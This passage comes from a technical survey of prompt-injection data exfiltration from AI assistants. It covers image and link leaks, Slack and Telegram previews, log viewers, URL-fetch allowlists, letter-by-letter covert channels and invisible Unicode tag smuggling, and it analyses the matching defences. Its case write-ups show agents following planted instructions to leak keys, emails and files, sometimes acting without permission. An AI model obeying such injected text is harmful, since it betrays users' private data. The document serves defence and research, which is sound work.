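The removal code protects only the products and notations it covers. In November 2025 a researcher reported that Google's programming tool Antigravity leaked data through markdown images. According to Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, the researcher said that Google had classified the behaviour as intended, although Google's list of known issues for Antigravity included data exfiltration as something it was working to fix. An undated article by the security company Checkmarx reports leaks through markdown in Gemini and in Microsoft's Copilot Chat.

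A less strict defense asks for the user's permission before loading an image. After Rehberger reported an image leak in Claude in July 2023, Anthropic closed the case within two weeks. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* shows the resulting "Show Image" button, which the user has to click before the picture loads. This prevents the leak when users ignore the picture, but those who click to see a chart still send the request, and few of them would think of it as sending anything.

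**Sanitizing** means parsing the reply and keeping only permitted elements. Web developers have long used sanitizers to stop outsiders from planting scripts in a page. A sanitizer designed for that purpose can treat images as harmless and let through the one that leaks the data. Reddy and Gujral recommend cutting replies down to "links, emphasis, plain images only", but an attacker who can choose a plain image's address can still use it to leak data. The sanitizer therefore has to check the address too, or remove the image.

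EchoLeak and SearchLeak add two conditions for the sanitizer. It should work on the structure that the renderer will display, because a separate text search for suspicious patterns may miss a form that the renderer accepts. It must also finish sanitizing each element before the browser receives it.

**A content security policy** doesn't depend on recognising markup. The browser compares each request's destination with the policy's list of allowed destinations and blocks the request if there is no match, whatever notation produced it. A policy on A2's display that permitted no outside images would have blocked the Mermaid leak even if nobody had known that Mermaid could load pictures. This makes a content security policy a good second barrier behind a sanitizer.

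Some products have no policy restricting where images can load from. In *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering in RAG Chatbot Frontend*, veganmosfet (2025) tested Dify, a platform for building chatbots that answer from a company's documents. By default, its chat page let the browser load images from any domain. Any chatbot published with these defaults has the same flaw, even if its publisher wrote no code.

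A policy can fail if its list of permitted hosts includes one that an attacker can use. Willison describes ForcedLeak, a 2025 attack on Salesforce's Agentforce assistant, in which the policy still permitted an expired domain. The researchers registered the domain and received customers' data on their own server. In January 2026 an attack on the mail assistant Superhuman used docs.google.com, which the policy permitted. Google Forms runs on that host and stores data sent in an ordinary page request, so the attacker's form collected the contents of dozens of emails. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes how Rehberger had earlier bypassed the policy of Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini.

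Wildcards make the list harder to assess. Copilot's entry for SharePoint covered every customer's SharePoint site, including any an attacker might rent. Allowing a domain in effect allows everything the domain can do. A policy can narrow this by naming a path as well as a host, which could separate Bing's stored pictures from its image search. But it cannot restrict the query string, the part of the address after a question mark, where an attacker can put data.

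Reddy and Gujral advise allowing only the application's own hosts, without wildcards. In their chart of defences, they rate a strict policy as effective against both the automatic image fetch and the relay through a permitted host. They ran no experiments, so the ratings are theoretical, and the one for the relay seems too generous. Teams and Bing both belong to Microsoft, so a rule allowing only "our own hosts" could have admitted either of them. The rating holds only if someone has checked that no permitted host forwards requests or stores them where an attacker can read them.

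**An image proxy** is a server that fetches pictures on the user's behalf. The application rewrites every image address so that the browser contacts the proxy instead of the outside server, which hides the user's network address from that server. The proxy alone doesn't protect the data, because it sends the outside server the same address that the model wrote, including any data in it. A proxy that fetches any address relays data to the attacker, as Teams and Bing did in the two Copilot attacks, and the operator has deliberately put it on the allowlist.

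Reddy and Gujral therefore propose a signed proxy. Trusted code attaches a cryptographic signature and an expiry time to each approved address, and the proxy rejects any address without a valid signature. The model can't forge the signature, so the proxy rejects an address the model builds from the spreadsheet unless the trusted code has signed it. If that code signs every image address in the reply, it also signs the attacker's.

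A safe version would sign addresses before the model can alter them, for example when a search service returns a set of pictures, and let the model refer to the pictures by number. Ines's assistant could then show "picture 3" but couldn't write a new address. The choice of picture could still leak information. If an attacker's server hosted the whole set, the attacker could learn from each request which picture the model had picked, and an injected instruction could make that choice depend on the spreadsheet. With eight pictures, each choice would reveal at most three bits, far less than a list of names. The operator can prevent this leak too by having the proxy fetch and store every picture in the set before the model sees it, so the outside server receives the same requests whichever picture the model chooses.

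## Link previews, log viewers and mail clients that render the output again

Suppose Ines's company fixes her chat pane so that it removes every outside image. The pane is then safe, but the assistant may also post its summary in her team's messaging channel or email it to her, and the company may keep a log of the conversation for its developers. The messaging app, mail client and log viewer each have their own renderer, so the fix to the chat pane doesn't change how they display the output.

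### Messaging apps that fetch links

When someone posts a link in Slack, Slack's servers visit the page and show a link preview, with the page's title and a picture, below the message. Developers call this unfurling. Like an image request, the visit discloses any private data in the address. An ordinary link is enough, so a sanitizer that removes images but keeps links gives no protection. Nobody has to click the link, or even open the message. A content security policy doesn't help either, because Slack's servers make the request.

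Rehberger warned about this in August 2024 in Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*. He posted a link through a Slack app and found a visit from "Slackbot-LinkExpanding" in his web server's log. Slack previews links by default, whether a person or an app posts them. The app can turn off previews for each message by setting two fields, one for links and one for media. Willison (2024), in a post with the same title, noted that Discord fetches links in the same way.

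Nine months later Rehberger reported that a Slack connector from Anthropic did not set those fields. The connector, one of the sample servers released with the Model Context Protocol, let an agent read and post Slack messages. In a demonstration in Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory*, a programmer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to analyse a source file that contained hidden instructions. The agent read a secret key from another file and posted a link with the key in its address. If such a link points to an image, Slack contacts the attacker's server several times, including once through its own image proxy.

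An operator can restrict this connector to a single private channel, but the preview bot also processes the messages there and passes the address to a server outside the company. Letting the agent post without approval can therefore be unsafe, even though only the channel's members can read the messages. A gateway that checks the channel's name would still allow the post because the channel is private.

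Anthropic archived the connector two days after Rehberger's report, and he could not tell whether the two events were related. The connector will not receive a patch, although people were still downloading it more than 14,000 times a week. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), an entry in a Spanish public vulnerability database, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of ten, while Rehberger scored it 7.5. Anyone still using the connector has to add the two settings to its code, which stopped the previews when Rehberger did it.

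In 2026 the problem turned up in many more products, as people began to reach their agents through messaging apps. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes a public test site. Visitors had their own agent send them a link to the site, which recorded whether a preview program fetched the link and what data arrived with it. OpenClaw, a popular agent that people can message from their phones, leaked data through Telegram in its default configuration. Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* reports that Microsoft Teams with agents from Copilot Studio also leaked data, as did Slack with certain bots. Visitors chose what to test and reported which agent they had used, so the results identify vulnerable combinations of agent and app but don't measure how common they are.

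The messaging company runs the program that requests the link preview, but the person who builds or configures the agent can often turn previews off. For OpenClaw on Telegram, the setting is one line in the agent's configuration file. PromptArmor wants messaging companies to offer preview settings for individual channels, so that previews could be off in a channel used by an agent and on in others.

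### A log viewer that displayed a blocked reply

An application can refuse to show a dangerous reply and still leave a copy for another program to display. To demonstrate this, PromptArmor used OpenAI's API to build a mock banking tool that checks customers' identities. The tool combined a customer's private details with material from six sources, one of which contained web text with a planted instruction. The model followed the instruction and wrote a markdown image with the customer's details in the image's address. A second language model that judged replies for the tool flagged this one, and the tool did not display it.

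A developer investigating the flag would probably open the conversation in OpenAI's log viewer. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* explains that the viewer displayed logged replies as markdown, so it loaded the image that the tool had blocked. The customer's passport details and finances then appeared in the attacker's server log.

Here the defence made the leak more likely, because a developer will open a flagged reply. Removing the image can also make a leak more likely, because it may leave an oddly empty answer. If the user gives that answer a thumbs-down, the rating can send the original reply to a developer for review. PromptArmor shows such an answer from the search service Perplexity, but only as an illustration, not as a demonstrated leak.

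The log viewer was a page on OpenAI's website, so OpenAI controlled how it displayed replies. The tool's developer could add a sanitizer or a content security policy to the tool, or display only plain text there, but these defences did not affect the log viewer. PromptArmor found the same fault in several screens where developers test agents before release. OpenAI's starter application for developers also lacked a defence, so products built on it could inherit the fault.

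PromptArmor reported the log viewer flaw on 17 November 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that sorts incoming vulnerability reports for OpenAI. After four follow-ups, the report was closed as "not applicable" on 4 December without OpenAI having seen it. OpenAI confirmed the flaw after PromptArmor published its findings, and on 22 January 2026 it reopened the report and indicated that a fix was under way. PromptArmor's timeline ends there and records no completed fix.

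A log viewer could avoid the fault by showing replies as plain text. Plain text would also be more useful to a developer investigating an attack, who needs to see the address the model wrote, which a rendered image hides.

### Messages to the user's own inbox

Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft agent that carries out office tasks with the user's own permissions. Microsoft says it asks before taking sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams. But PromptArmor found that Cowork sent messages immediately when the recipient was the user, and that users had no setting to change this.

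PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes how an attacker could exploit the exception, which seems reasonable because the user is already entitled to read anything the agent can find. The victim had installed a skill (a file of instructions for a particular kind of task) from the internet, and the attacker had written five of its 81 lines. When the victim asked for a recap of the week's work, Cowork used the skill and posted the recap to the victim in Teams, with images whose addresses pointed to the attacker's server. Teams requested the images when the victim opened the message. Email opened in Outlook carries the same risk.

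Each image address contained a download link for one of the victim's files. Cowork can obtain pre-authorised links, which let anyone who has one download the file, so the attacker didn't need to fit the file's contents into the address. The attack worked in all five trials, and the wording of the victim's request made no difference as long as Cowork used the skill. Cowork leaked more documents with the model set to Claude Opus 4.7 than when it chose the model automatically, because Opus searched more thoroughly for recent work.

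Teams made the request, and Microsoft controlled both Teams and the rule that let the message through. That rule checked only the recipient. Like the limit to one private Slack channel, it was based on the assumption that a message reveals its contents only to the people who can read it.

Requiring approval for these messages would offer limited protection. Cowork's approval prompt can show a preview of an email or a Teams message. In this attack, the user would have seen the right recipient and a plausible recap, but if the preview displayed images as pictures, it would not show their addresses. A user could find the addresses in the technical details under "Show parameters", but few people would check these for a message to themselves. If the preview loaded outside images, it would leak the data before the user decided whether to approve the message. Users can also turn off further prompts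 for similar actions in the same conversation. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) advises companies to forbid this for actions such as sending email.

PromptArmor described the problem as a design risk, not a specific bug, and its report mentions no reply or fix from Microsoft. In June 2026, after the report, Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* still described an approval step before Cowork sends email or posts in Teams, with no mention of an exception. By August, Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* listed "actions involving other people, such as sending emails or messages" among those that need approval. This wording is compatible with the exception, but it doesn't warn users that a message to themselves can disclose data to someone else. On 19 August 2026, Microsoft mitigated a different Cowork flaw, described in PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork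 Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*. That flaw let sandboxed code reach outside servers and did not depend on how Teams or Outlook displays messages.

In the meantime, administrators can stop Cowork from obtaining download links by blocking downloads from chosen SharePoint sites, or for files with a chosen sensitivity label. However, people can then view the affected files only in a browser and can't print them or open them in Word or Excel. Cowork can also still read the files, so an injected instruction could have it copy a few names or figures into an image address instead.

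### Where to put the restriction

A designer can either make the output safe once, when software stores or sends it, or apply the same restrictions in every program that later displays it.

Slack's two fields are an example of the first approach. The restriction is sent with the message, so the agent's developer doesn't need to know who will read it or on what device. For a destination without such fields, the sending code can remove outside images and links from the message, but this also removes harmless links that readers may have wanted.

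The designer of the sending code also has to anticipate what later programs will act on. A bare web address does nothing in a plain-text log, but Slack fetches it. The OpenAI log viewer acted on markdown, and the Cowork attack used HTML image elements. A filter written for one destination can therefore miss text that is dangerous in another, and stored text may outlast the programs the designer had in mind. A filter strict enough for all of them would also remove evidence from logs that investigators need.

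The second approach preserves the text, but data can leak if even one renderer is forgotten. After OpenAI began checking image addresses in ChatGPT, Rehberger found that the ChatGPT apps for macOS and iOS lacked the check. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he adds that some developers in a large company may not know such a protection exists, which he has often seen in his own work. Many renderers also belong to someone other than the developer, as OpenAI's log viewer did in the case of the banking tool.

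Even a company that controls the renderer may not want to restrict it for everyone. If Outlook blocked all external images, newsletters and customers' messages would lose their pictures too. Outlook could block images only in messages from agents, but each message would then need a reliable label showing its origin, and the label would have to remain when a user forwards the message or pastes it into another one.

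The better choice depends on who controls the later display. When an agent's message goes into another company's software, the operator should restrict it before sending, because it may have no control afterward. For its own logs, the operator should keep the original text and make sure every viewer shows it as plain text. In the Cowork case, Microsoft controls both the sending and the display, and could remove outside images from any message that Cowork sends without approval. Users would lose little, since a recap of their own files rarely needs an outside image, and they could still receive recaps without an approval prompt.

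Ines's team would notice the restriction more. With previews off, a link from the assistant to a shared budget document would show only the address, without the title that tells colleagues what the document is. Rehberger suggests a setting for the Slack connector that keeps previews off by default and allows them for listed domains. The company would then have to decide which domains are safe to contact using an address the model wrote.

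## Rules for which web addresses an agent may fetch

The same decision arises when Ines's assistant reads the web. Her gateway lets it fetch pages without approval because reading seems to change nothing. But a page request, like the chat pane's image requests, sends the full address to the server's owner, including any name the model has written into it. Unlike the image requests, page requests go through the gateway, which could refuse them if it had a good rule for judging addresses.

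Operators mostly use one of three rules. They let an agent fetch any address on a trusted domain, or only addresses that the user typed or a search returned, or only addresses that an independent web crawler has already found.

### How often an unrestricted agent leaks

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, measured how often an agent leaks data through its web requests. They built a small agent around the open model Qwen2.5-7B, gave it a tool for making web requests and put a secret, such as an access key, in its context. The user always asked the agent to summarise a page. The agent's software automatically fetched the page and added its text to the context, including the title and a description in the page's metadata that human visitors rarely see. This text included an instruction, presented as a routine check, to request an address containing the secret. A separate server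 recorded whatever reached the attacker.

The tests varied where the instruction appeared (title, metadata, body or link text), whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether it was told to send the secret in one request or in four pieces. Each of the 16 combinations ran 30 times. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%. In 95% of those cases its reply to the user looked harmless, so checking only the replies would have missed nearly all of the leaks. In 120 runs with harmless pages, it never contacted the server.

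Splitting the secret across four requests made the attack less reliable but each request less suspicious. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 238 of 240 runs when the instruction called for one request and in 185 of 240 when it called for four. The first request contained sensitive data in 97% of the single-request runs and 26% of the split ones, and four characters of a key can pass for routine usage data. The 26% may not be reliable, though. The paper reports a lower share, 16%, for the first three requests together, which is impossible under its own definition because those three include the first. It also doesn't report how often all four pieces arrived, so the attacker could have rebuilt the whole secret in at most 185 runs and perhaps far fewer.

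Lan and colleagues then tested defences against the simplest version of the attack, in which the instruction was in the page's body and the agent sent the secret in one request. They ran the attack 30 times against each defence.

| Defence | Runs with an attempt | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Warning in the system prompt | 20 | 20 |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
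| Warning and tags | 17 | 17 |
| Domain allowlist | 30 | 0 |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 25 | 0 |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 7 | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0 | 0 |

The warning and the tags work only if the model follows them, and it often didn't. The other defences are ordinary code that runs when the tool does, but their tests were easy. Lan and colleagues deliberately chose an attacker's domain that was clearly off the allowlist, so the allowlist was almost certain to block it. The filter for suspicious addresses refused any path containing the word "collect", which appears in the paper's sample attack addresses. The filter for random-looking values had no such values to block. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided them while the filter was on, but a filter that runs after the model has written its call can't influence that call unless something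 tells the model about the filter. None of the defences was tested against the split attack.

The experiments indicate that code outside the model enforces an address rule far more dependably than a warning in the prompt, but they don't establish which rule to enforce. The 88% figure isn't an estimate for commercial products, because the model was small, the secret was in plain view and the standard prompt had no security instructions. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models could do worse because they are better at following instructions. In Mellafe Zuvic's tests, however, flagship models attempted forbidden actions much less often than cheap ones.

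### Trusted domains

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why a list of allowed domains isn't enough, though such a list is easy to write and explain. First, many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a check of the first domain can approve a request that ends at an attacker's server. Second, people visit far more sites than any list can hold, so a strict list produces frequent false alarms, which can "train people to click through prompts without thinking".

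The first problem had already occurred in ChatGPT. Bing's search results use bing.com links that forward the visitor to the result's site. According to *TRA-2025-06* (2025), an advisory from the security company Tenable, these links passed ChatGPT's address check at the time, and images behind them loaded. An operator can fix this by checking every address in a chain of redirects before following it.

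A flaw in Claude Code let the agent fetch anything from huggingface.co, a site where anyone can publish AI models, without asking the user. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, explains that the site counts downloads of each model. An attacker could publish several models and plant instructions that made the agent leak data by downloading some of them and not others. The attacker could then work out the data from the changes in the counts. Checking redirects would not have prevented this, because the agent contacted only the trusted site. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163.

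Checks that compare domain names can also fail. According to Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24052*, an older version of Claude Code checked only whether an address began with a trusted name, so an attacker could pass the check by registering a longer domain that began with that name. Anthropic also warns developers about domains that look identical to trusted ones on screen but contain a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one.

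### Addresses the user typed or a search returned

In September 2025 Anthropic released a web fetch tool for developers with a different rule, which bars the model from composing addresses. According to a version of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* from before July 2026, an address had to appear earlier in the conversation, in a user's message, a result from one of the developer's own tools, or a previous web search or fetch. Anthropic's software enforces this, so an injected instruction to add a salary to the end of an address fails even if the model obeys it.

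This greatly reduces how much data one request can carry. The tool accepts addresses of up to 250 characters. Suppose the attacker's domain and other fixed parts take up 50. If the model could fill the other 200 with lower-case letters and digits, each character would carry log₂ 36 ≈ 5.17 bits, and all 200 would carry about 1,034 bits, enough for a long list of names.

When the tool came out, Willison (2025) pointed out that many applications paste outside text into what the software treats as the user's message, so an address "the user provided" can come from a stranger. Results from the developer's own tools can also contain a stranger's addresses. If Ines's assistant used this rule, its mail tool would return the stranger's email as a tool result, and every web address in the email would become permitted. The stranger couldn't get the model to write a name into an address, but he could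 supply an address for each letter and get the model to fetch them in the order that spells the name.

The security company Radware used this method against ChatGPT, which at the time opened addresses only exactly as given. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a list with one address for each letter, each digit and the space. Radware reported the flaw in September 2025 and OpenAI patched it in mid-December, according to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*. The news article *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that after the patch, ChatGPT opened a link from an email only if the link was in a public index or the user had supplied it.

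In July 2026 Ayush Paul disclosed a related hole in Anthropic's rule (Willison, 2026). The fetch tool in Claude, Anthropic's assistant, could follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site whose pages offered a link for each letter and gave Claude a pretext for spelling out details about the user by following them. Claude drew on its memory of earlier chats, and the links it chose revealed the user's name, home city and employer. The site showed these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the site in a browser would not have seen them.

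Paul had never told Claude his home city. Claude inferred it from the name of a high-school hackathon, according to dyb's blog post on the case, *The Read-Only Lie*. So a user who deletes every sensitive statement from memory could still have sensitive information leaked if the model can infer it from what remains.

Anthropic said it had already found the vulnerability internally. The company fixed it by preventing the tool from following links in pages the tool has fetched. As a result, the assistant can no longer open the next page of a manual unless a search returns that page or the user pastes its address. dyb proposes a looser rule that would allow links only on domains the user has named in the conversation.

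### Addresses an independent crawler has seen

Under a rule described in OpenAI's January 2026 post, before ChatGPT loads a web address automatically, its software checks whether that exact address is in a record built by OpenAI's crawler, a program that visits public web pages and records their addresses. The rule doesn't consider the site's reputation or where the link appeared in the conversation. The crawler has no access to users' chats or accounts, so any address in the record existed independently of the user's conversation, and the model almost certainly did not compose it from the user's data. This isolation is essential because if the crawler also collected addresses from chats, one containing a colleague's salary could end up in the record.

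If the address is missing from the record, ChatGPT either looks for another source or asks the user through a dialog titled "Check this link is safe". The dialog shows the address, which the user can copy or open, and a warning that the link is unverified and may share conversation data with another site. OpenAI calls this mechanism Safe Url. By March 2026, OpenAI was also applying it to page visits in its Atlas browser and to the searches and page visits of Deep Research, a feature that compiles reports from many sources.

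Some links are useful because they contain personal information. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a user who asks where to buy a car and receives a link to a car site's search results for London, where the user lives. The link discloses the user's city, and only the user can decide whether that's acceptable. Some sites also ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, so ChatGPT requires confirmation for every link to them. OpenAI objects to domain lists because too many warnings make people careless, but that objection also applies to its own dialog. The exact check should cause fewer warnings for ordinary public articles, but the January post gives no figures for how often the dialog appears or people click through it.

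OpenAI says the mechanism guarantees only one thing, "preventing the agent from quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself". The company doesn't promise that a page is truthful or free of injected instructions. An attacker's own page passes the check once the crawler has found it.

### How much the choice of address reveals

The guarantee covers only what an address contains, so an attacker can still learn something from which address the agent fetches. Someone with 36 ordinary pages in OpenAI's index could assign each one a letter or digit, then plant an instruction to visit them in an order that spells out private data. Rehberger described the idea in 2023. He notes on Embrace The Red that OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, the paper behind its January post.

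The number of permitted addresses limits how much each request can leak. If the model chooses among N addresses, one request distinguishes at most N possibilities, so it conveys at most log₂ N bits, and k requests convey at most k log₂ N bits. With 36 addresses, each request carries up to 5.17 bits and ten carry up to 51.7, enough for any string of ten letters and digits.

Rehberger suggests making the attack harder by not letting the agent contact the same address twice in a session, either through an outright ban or by storing the first response and reusing it. If each address works only once, the number of possible messages depends on whether the attacker can see the order of the requests:

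| Ten requests among 36 addresses | Possible messages | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats allowed, order visible | 36¹⁰ ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 51.7 |
| No repeats, order visible | 36!/26! ≈ 9.2 × 10¹⁴ | 49.7 |
| No repeats, order hidden | 36!/(26! × 10!) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁸ | 27.9 |

An agent usually waits for one page before fetching the next, and a server log records the time of each request, so the attacker can normally see the order. The ban then removes two of the nearly 52 bits that ten visits could otherwise carry. The attacker can avoid repeated letters with a slightly more complicated code. If something scrambles the order, the ten visits can still distinguish about 254 million messages.

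The attacker can also recover the full 51.7 bits by publishing 360 pages, a separate set of 36 for each of the ten positions in the message. The agent then never visits a page twice, and the order in which its requests arrive no longer matters because each page corresponds to one position. A rule that allows only one visit to each page therefore helps little on its own.

It would have had no effect on Paul's site, where each address contained the letters chosen so far plus one more. So no address repeated, and the last one spelled out the whole word. dyb counts 27 links on each page, or 4.75 bits per request, and estimates that Paul extracted about 30 characters, or 143 bits.

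OpenAI's rule works much better against this design. To let the model spell any ten-character word, Paul would have needed the crawler to record about 206 trillion addresses (27¹⁰) for the last step alone. Getting it to record a fixed set of a few hundred pages is still feasible, so the rule slows the leak but doesn't stop it.

The number of fetches affects the size of a leak more than the number of permitted addresses does. Halving the list of addresses reduces what each fetch can leak by only one bit, whereas halving the number of fetches halves the whole leak. Anthropic's tool lets developers limit fetches with the max_uses setting, but there is no limit by default. With 36 permitted addresses, a limit of five would cap the leak at 25.8 bits, but the limit applies to each request the developer's application sends to the model, so a long conversation can leak more.

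dyb suggests that operators also flag a rapid series of requests to one site in which each address is one character longer than the last. This would have caught Paul's attack, but not one that used a fixed set of pages.

Small leaks can be serious. A single bit can reveal whether a given colleague is on Ines's redundancy list, and one visit to one of 36 pages could identify which of 36 departments will close. These figures exclude anything the attacker learns from the timing or number of requests.

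### Reading only stored copies

An attacker cannot learn from which page an agent opens if the attacker's server never receives a request. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a setting that limits browsing to stored copies, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. This resembles the image proxy that fetches every picture before the model chooses one. OpenAI introduced the setting for organisations in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June.

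The Lockdown Mode setting makes ChatGPT considerably less useful. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, search results may be stale or missing. Deep Research and agent mode are off, and ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary replies. OpenAI still doesn't guarantee that no data can escape. For instance, some organisations let ChatGPT write to connected apps, where an outsider may be able to see the result. The setting also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

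Users can switch Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. Someone in Ines's position could open the redundancy list in a protected chat and look up the auditors in an unprotected one. But Lockdown Mode doesn't change how memory works, so any details carried over from the protected chat could be in ChatGPT's context when it fetches live pages in the unprotected one.

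## Links the user clicks and data hidden in invisible characters

The rules on fetching don't cover an address that Ines opens herself. Suppose the stranger's paragraph makes the assistant end its budget summary with a link labelled "Full report". Like the image address, the link points to the stranger's server and contains names from the redundancy list, but her browser sends the names only when Ines clicks it.

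When Ines clicks the link, her own browser sends the request, so on her company's network it looks like an employee visiting a website. The gateway receives nothing, and a content security policy that limits where images load from doesn't limit where a user can go by clicking.

A click can also start an attack. In SearchLeak, the victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link that delivered the attacker's instructions, and an image then carried the data out. According to the United Nations University (UNU), Varonis found three Copilot flaws in 2026 that a single harmless-looking link could trigger. A mail filter might catch a link like that on its way in, but it can't catch Ines's link, because the assistant writes it inside the chat.

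### Whether a click is consent

Microsoft relies on the user's explicit consent where it can't otherwise rule out harm. Its example is Copilot in Outlook, which drafts an email that the user must approve and send. The user knows that they are sending a message and can see who will receive it and what it says. In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) similarly asks that the user see the action and the data involved before an agent runs a tool. Clicking a link would count as consent to a disclosure only if the user had the same information.

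Most clicks don't meet the first condition, because people click links to get information and few think of the address as a message. Whether a click meets the other two conditions depends on how the link looks.

A link's short label hides both where the link leads and what data its address contains. In December 2023 Rehberger showed that a planted instruction could make Amazon Q for Business, an assistant for company data, display a link labeled only "Sign In". The link's address contained a summary of the user's messages, according to Embrace The Red's *AWS Fixes Data Exfiltration Attack Angle in Amazon Q for Business*. In 2025 the security researcher Adam Logue got Microsoft 365 Copilot to draw a Mermaid diagram that looked like a login button with a padlock. The button's link contained the text of the victim's emails, according to the news site Red Hot Cyber.

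Showing the link's full address reveals which server would receive the data, but often not what the data is. Logue's attack encoded the emails in hexadecimal, which turns each letter into two digits, so "Ines" becomes 496e6573. Ines could see that she didn't recognise the server's name, but she couldn't tell that the rest of the address contained her colleagues' names, because ordinary addresses often contain similar strings.

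A link to a trusted domain can still send data to an attacker. Google's programming notebook Colab put a google.com address in front of every link its assistant wrote, so a click first opened a confirmation page showing the real destination. Embrace The Red's *Google Colab AI* (2024) reports that links to Google's own domains skipped this page. Rehberger therefore pointed a link at Apps Script, a Google service that runs small programs for anyone with an account. His program received the user's name, email address and source code. A user who inspected the link would have seen a Google address and reasonably concluded that the data was staying with Google. A redirect that forwards visitors without a confirmation page misleads them in the same way.

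Clicking a link is at best consent to visit a page. It could also be consent to share data if the software named the final recipient and showed the data in plain words, for instance "This link tells the car site that you live in London". Software can do this when the address has a few readable parameters, but not when it contains an arbitrary encoded string, so in that case it can't ask the user for meaningful consent.

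### Text that doesn't show on screen

A suspicious reader can inspect a visible address, but Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character in the world's writing systems, makes it possible to hide what that reader would look for.

Unicode includes a set of tag characters that mirror ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. Each one sits at a fixed distance from its visible twin:

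tag character = ASCII character + E0000 (in hexadecimal)

Unicode has a tag character for each of the 95 printable ASCII characters, enough to write any English text, password or sign-in code. These tags run from U+E0020 to U+E007E. The letter A, for example, is U+0041, and its tag is U+E0041. The legitimate use of tags is to select variants of an emoji, such as particular flags, according to *Ascii Smuggling*, from the manual of garak, a tool for testing models. Programs are officially supposed to display nothing for a tag character, according to Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024), but some draw a box or a blank.

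When a browser requests an address that contains tag characters, it encodes each character's four bytes, writing each byte as a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits. The hidden A arrives at the server as %F3%A0%81%81. A six-digit sign-in code that takes up no space in the chat pane therefore appears as 72 characters in the attacker's log. The attacker can decode these and subtract the fixed distance from each character to recover the code.

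Attackers use invisible characters for two purposes that need separate defences. One is to hide instructions in the model's input, so that a person who checks an email or file sees nothing wrong but the model reads the hidden text. In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, vict0ni describes a calendar invitation with the visible title "Meeting." When Gemini read the event to its user, it gave the title as "Meeting. It is optional." Hidden text could also replace the organiser's name and the meeting link, and the user didn't have to accept the invitation first.

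The other purpose is to hide data on its way out. Here the model writes the invisible characters, perhaps because a visible instruction told it to. Since this attack uses the model's output and the calendar trick uses its input, cleaning only one of them leaves the other attack possible.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024

Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes Rehberger's attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which combined hidden output with a clickable link. The victim asked Copilot about an email or shared document that contained planted instructions. Copilot followed them and searched the victim's mailbox for other messages without asking permission. It then wrote a harmless-looking link, with the contents of a message attached in invisible tag characters, and encouraged the victim to click it.

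On 17 January 2024, Rehberger told Microsoft that Copilot was vulnerable to hidden characters. Microsoft closed the report a day later as low severity. He objected that the flaw would be more severe as part of a longer attack, and in February he submitted such an attack, which stole sales figures. A version in March stole sign-in codes for Slack.

The attack had stopped working by 2 July, and Rehberger dates the fix to that month. Microsoft didn't answer when he asked what it had changed. He had advised the company not to display tag characters, make links clickable or run tools automatically. Copilot had apparently stopped displaying links some months before he published in August, so Microsoft probably followed at least his advice about links.

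Removing links properly takes some care. Zenity Labs' *Outsmarting Copilot* shows Copilot writing, in Russian, that to protect the user's privacy it had removed a link, but those words were a working link to the outside address. The researchers had asked for the link directly, so this wasn't a complete attack, but another of their links contained an earlier message from the chat.

### Current products and the vendors' reasons

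Microsoft has since relaxed its restriction. It announced in *SafeLinks Protection for Links Generated by M365 Copilot Chat and Office Apps* (UrjaGandhi, 2025) that Copilot Chat would keep a link if it appears in the grounding data, the material Copilot used for its answer. Copilot also checks a link's reputation when the user clicks it. An exact comparison would still remove a link that the model composed from private data, because that link wouldn't appear in the grounding data. But the grounding data can include a stranger's email, and the model could still leak a few bits with each click through its choice among the links in that email.

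Logue's login button came after this announcement, which suggests that the rule for chat links didn't cover diagrams. According to Cyber Security News, Microsoft fixed that flaw in September 2025 by removing links from the diagrams.

Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* tested the same channel in Google's Gemini. Gemini blocked outside images but still displayed links whose addresses could carry data. Checkmarx reported this on 5 October 2025, and Google closed the report four days later with the status "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". In its letter, Google instead said that the risk was not severe enough to track as a security bug.

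The reasons don't support each other well. A fix may be infeasible if it means removing every outside link from an assistant whose job includes finding web pages, but that is unrelated to how much data a click can expose. Google's general rules for rewarding bug reports exclude flaws that need "exceedingly unlikely user interaction", but clicking a link in an answer the user just asked for is not unlikely.

 

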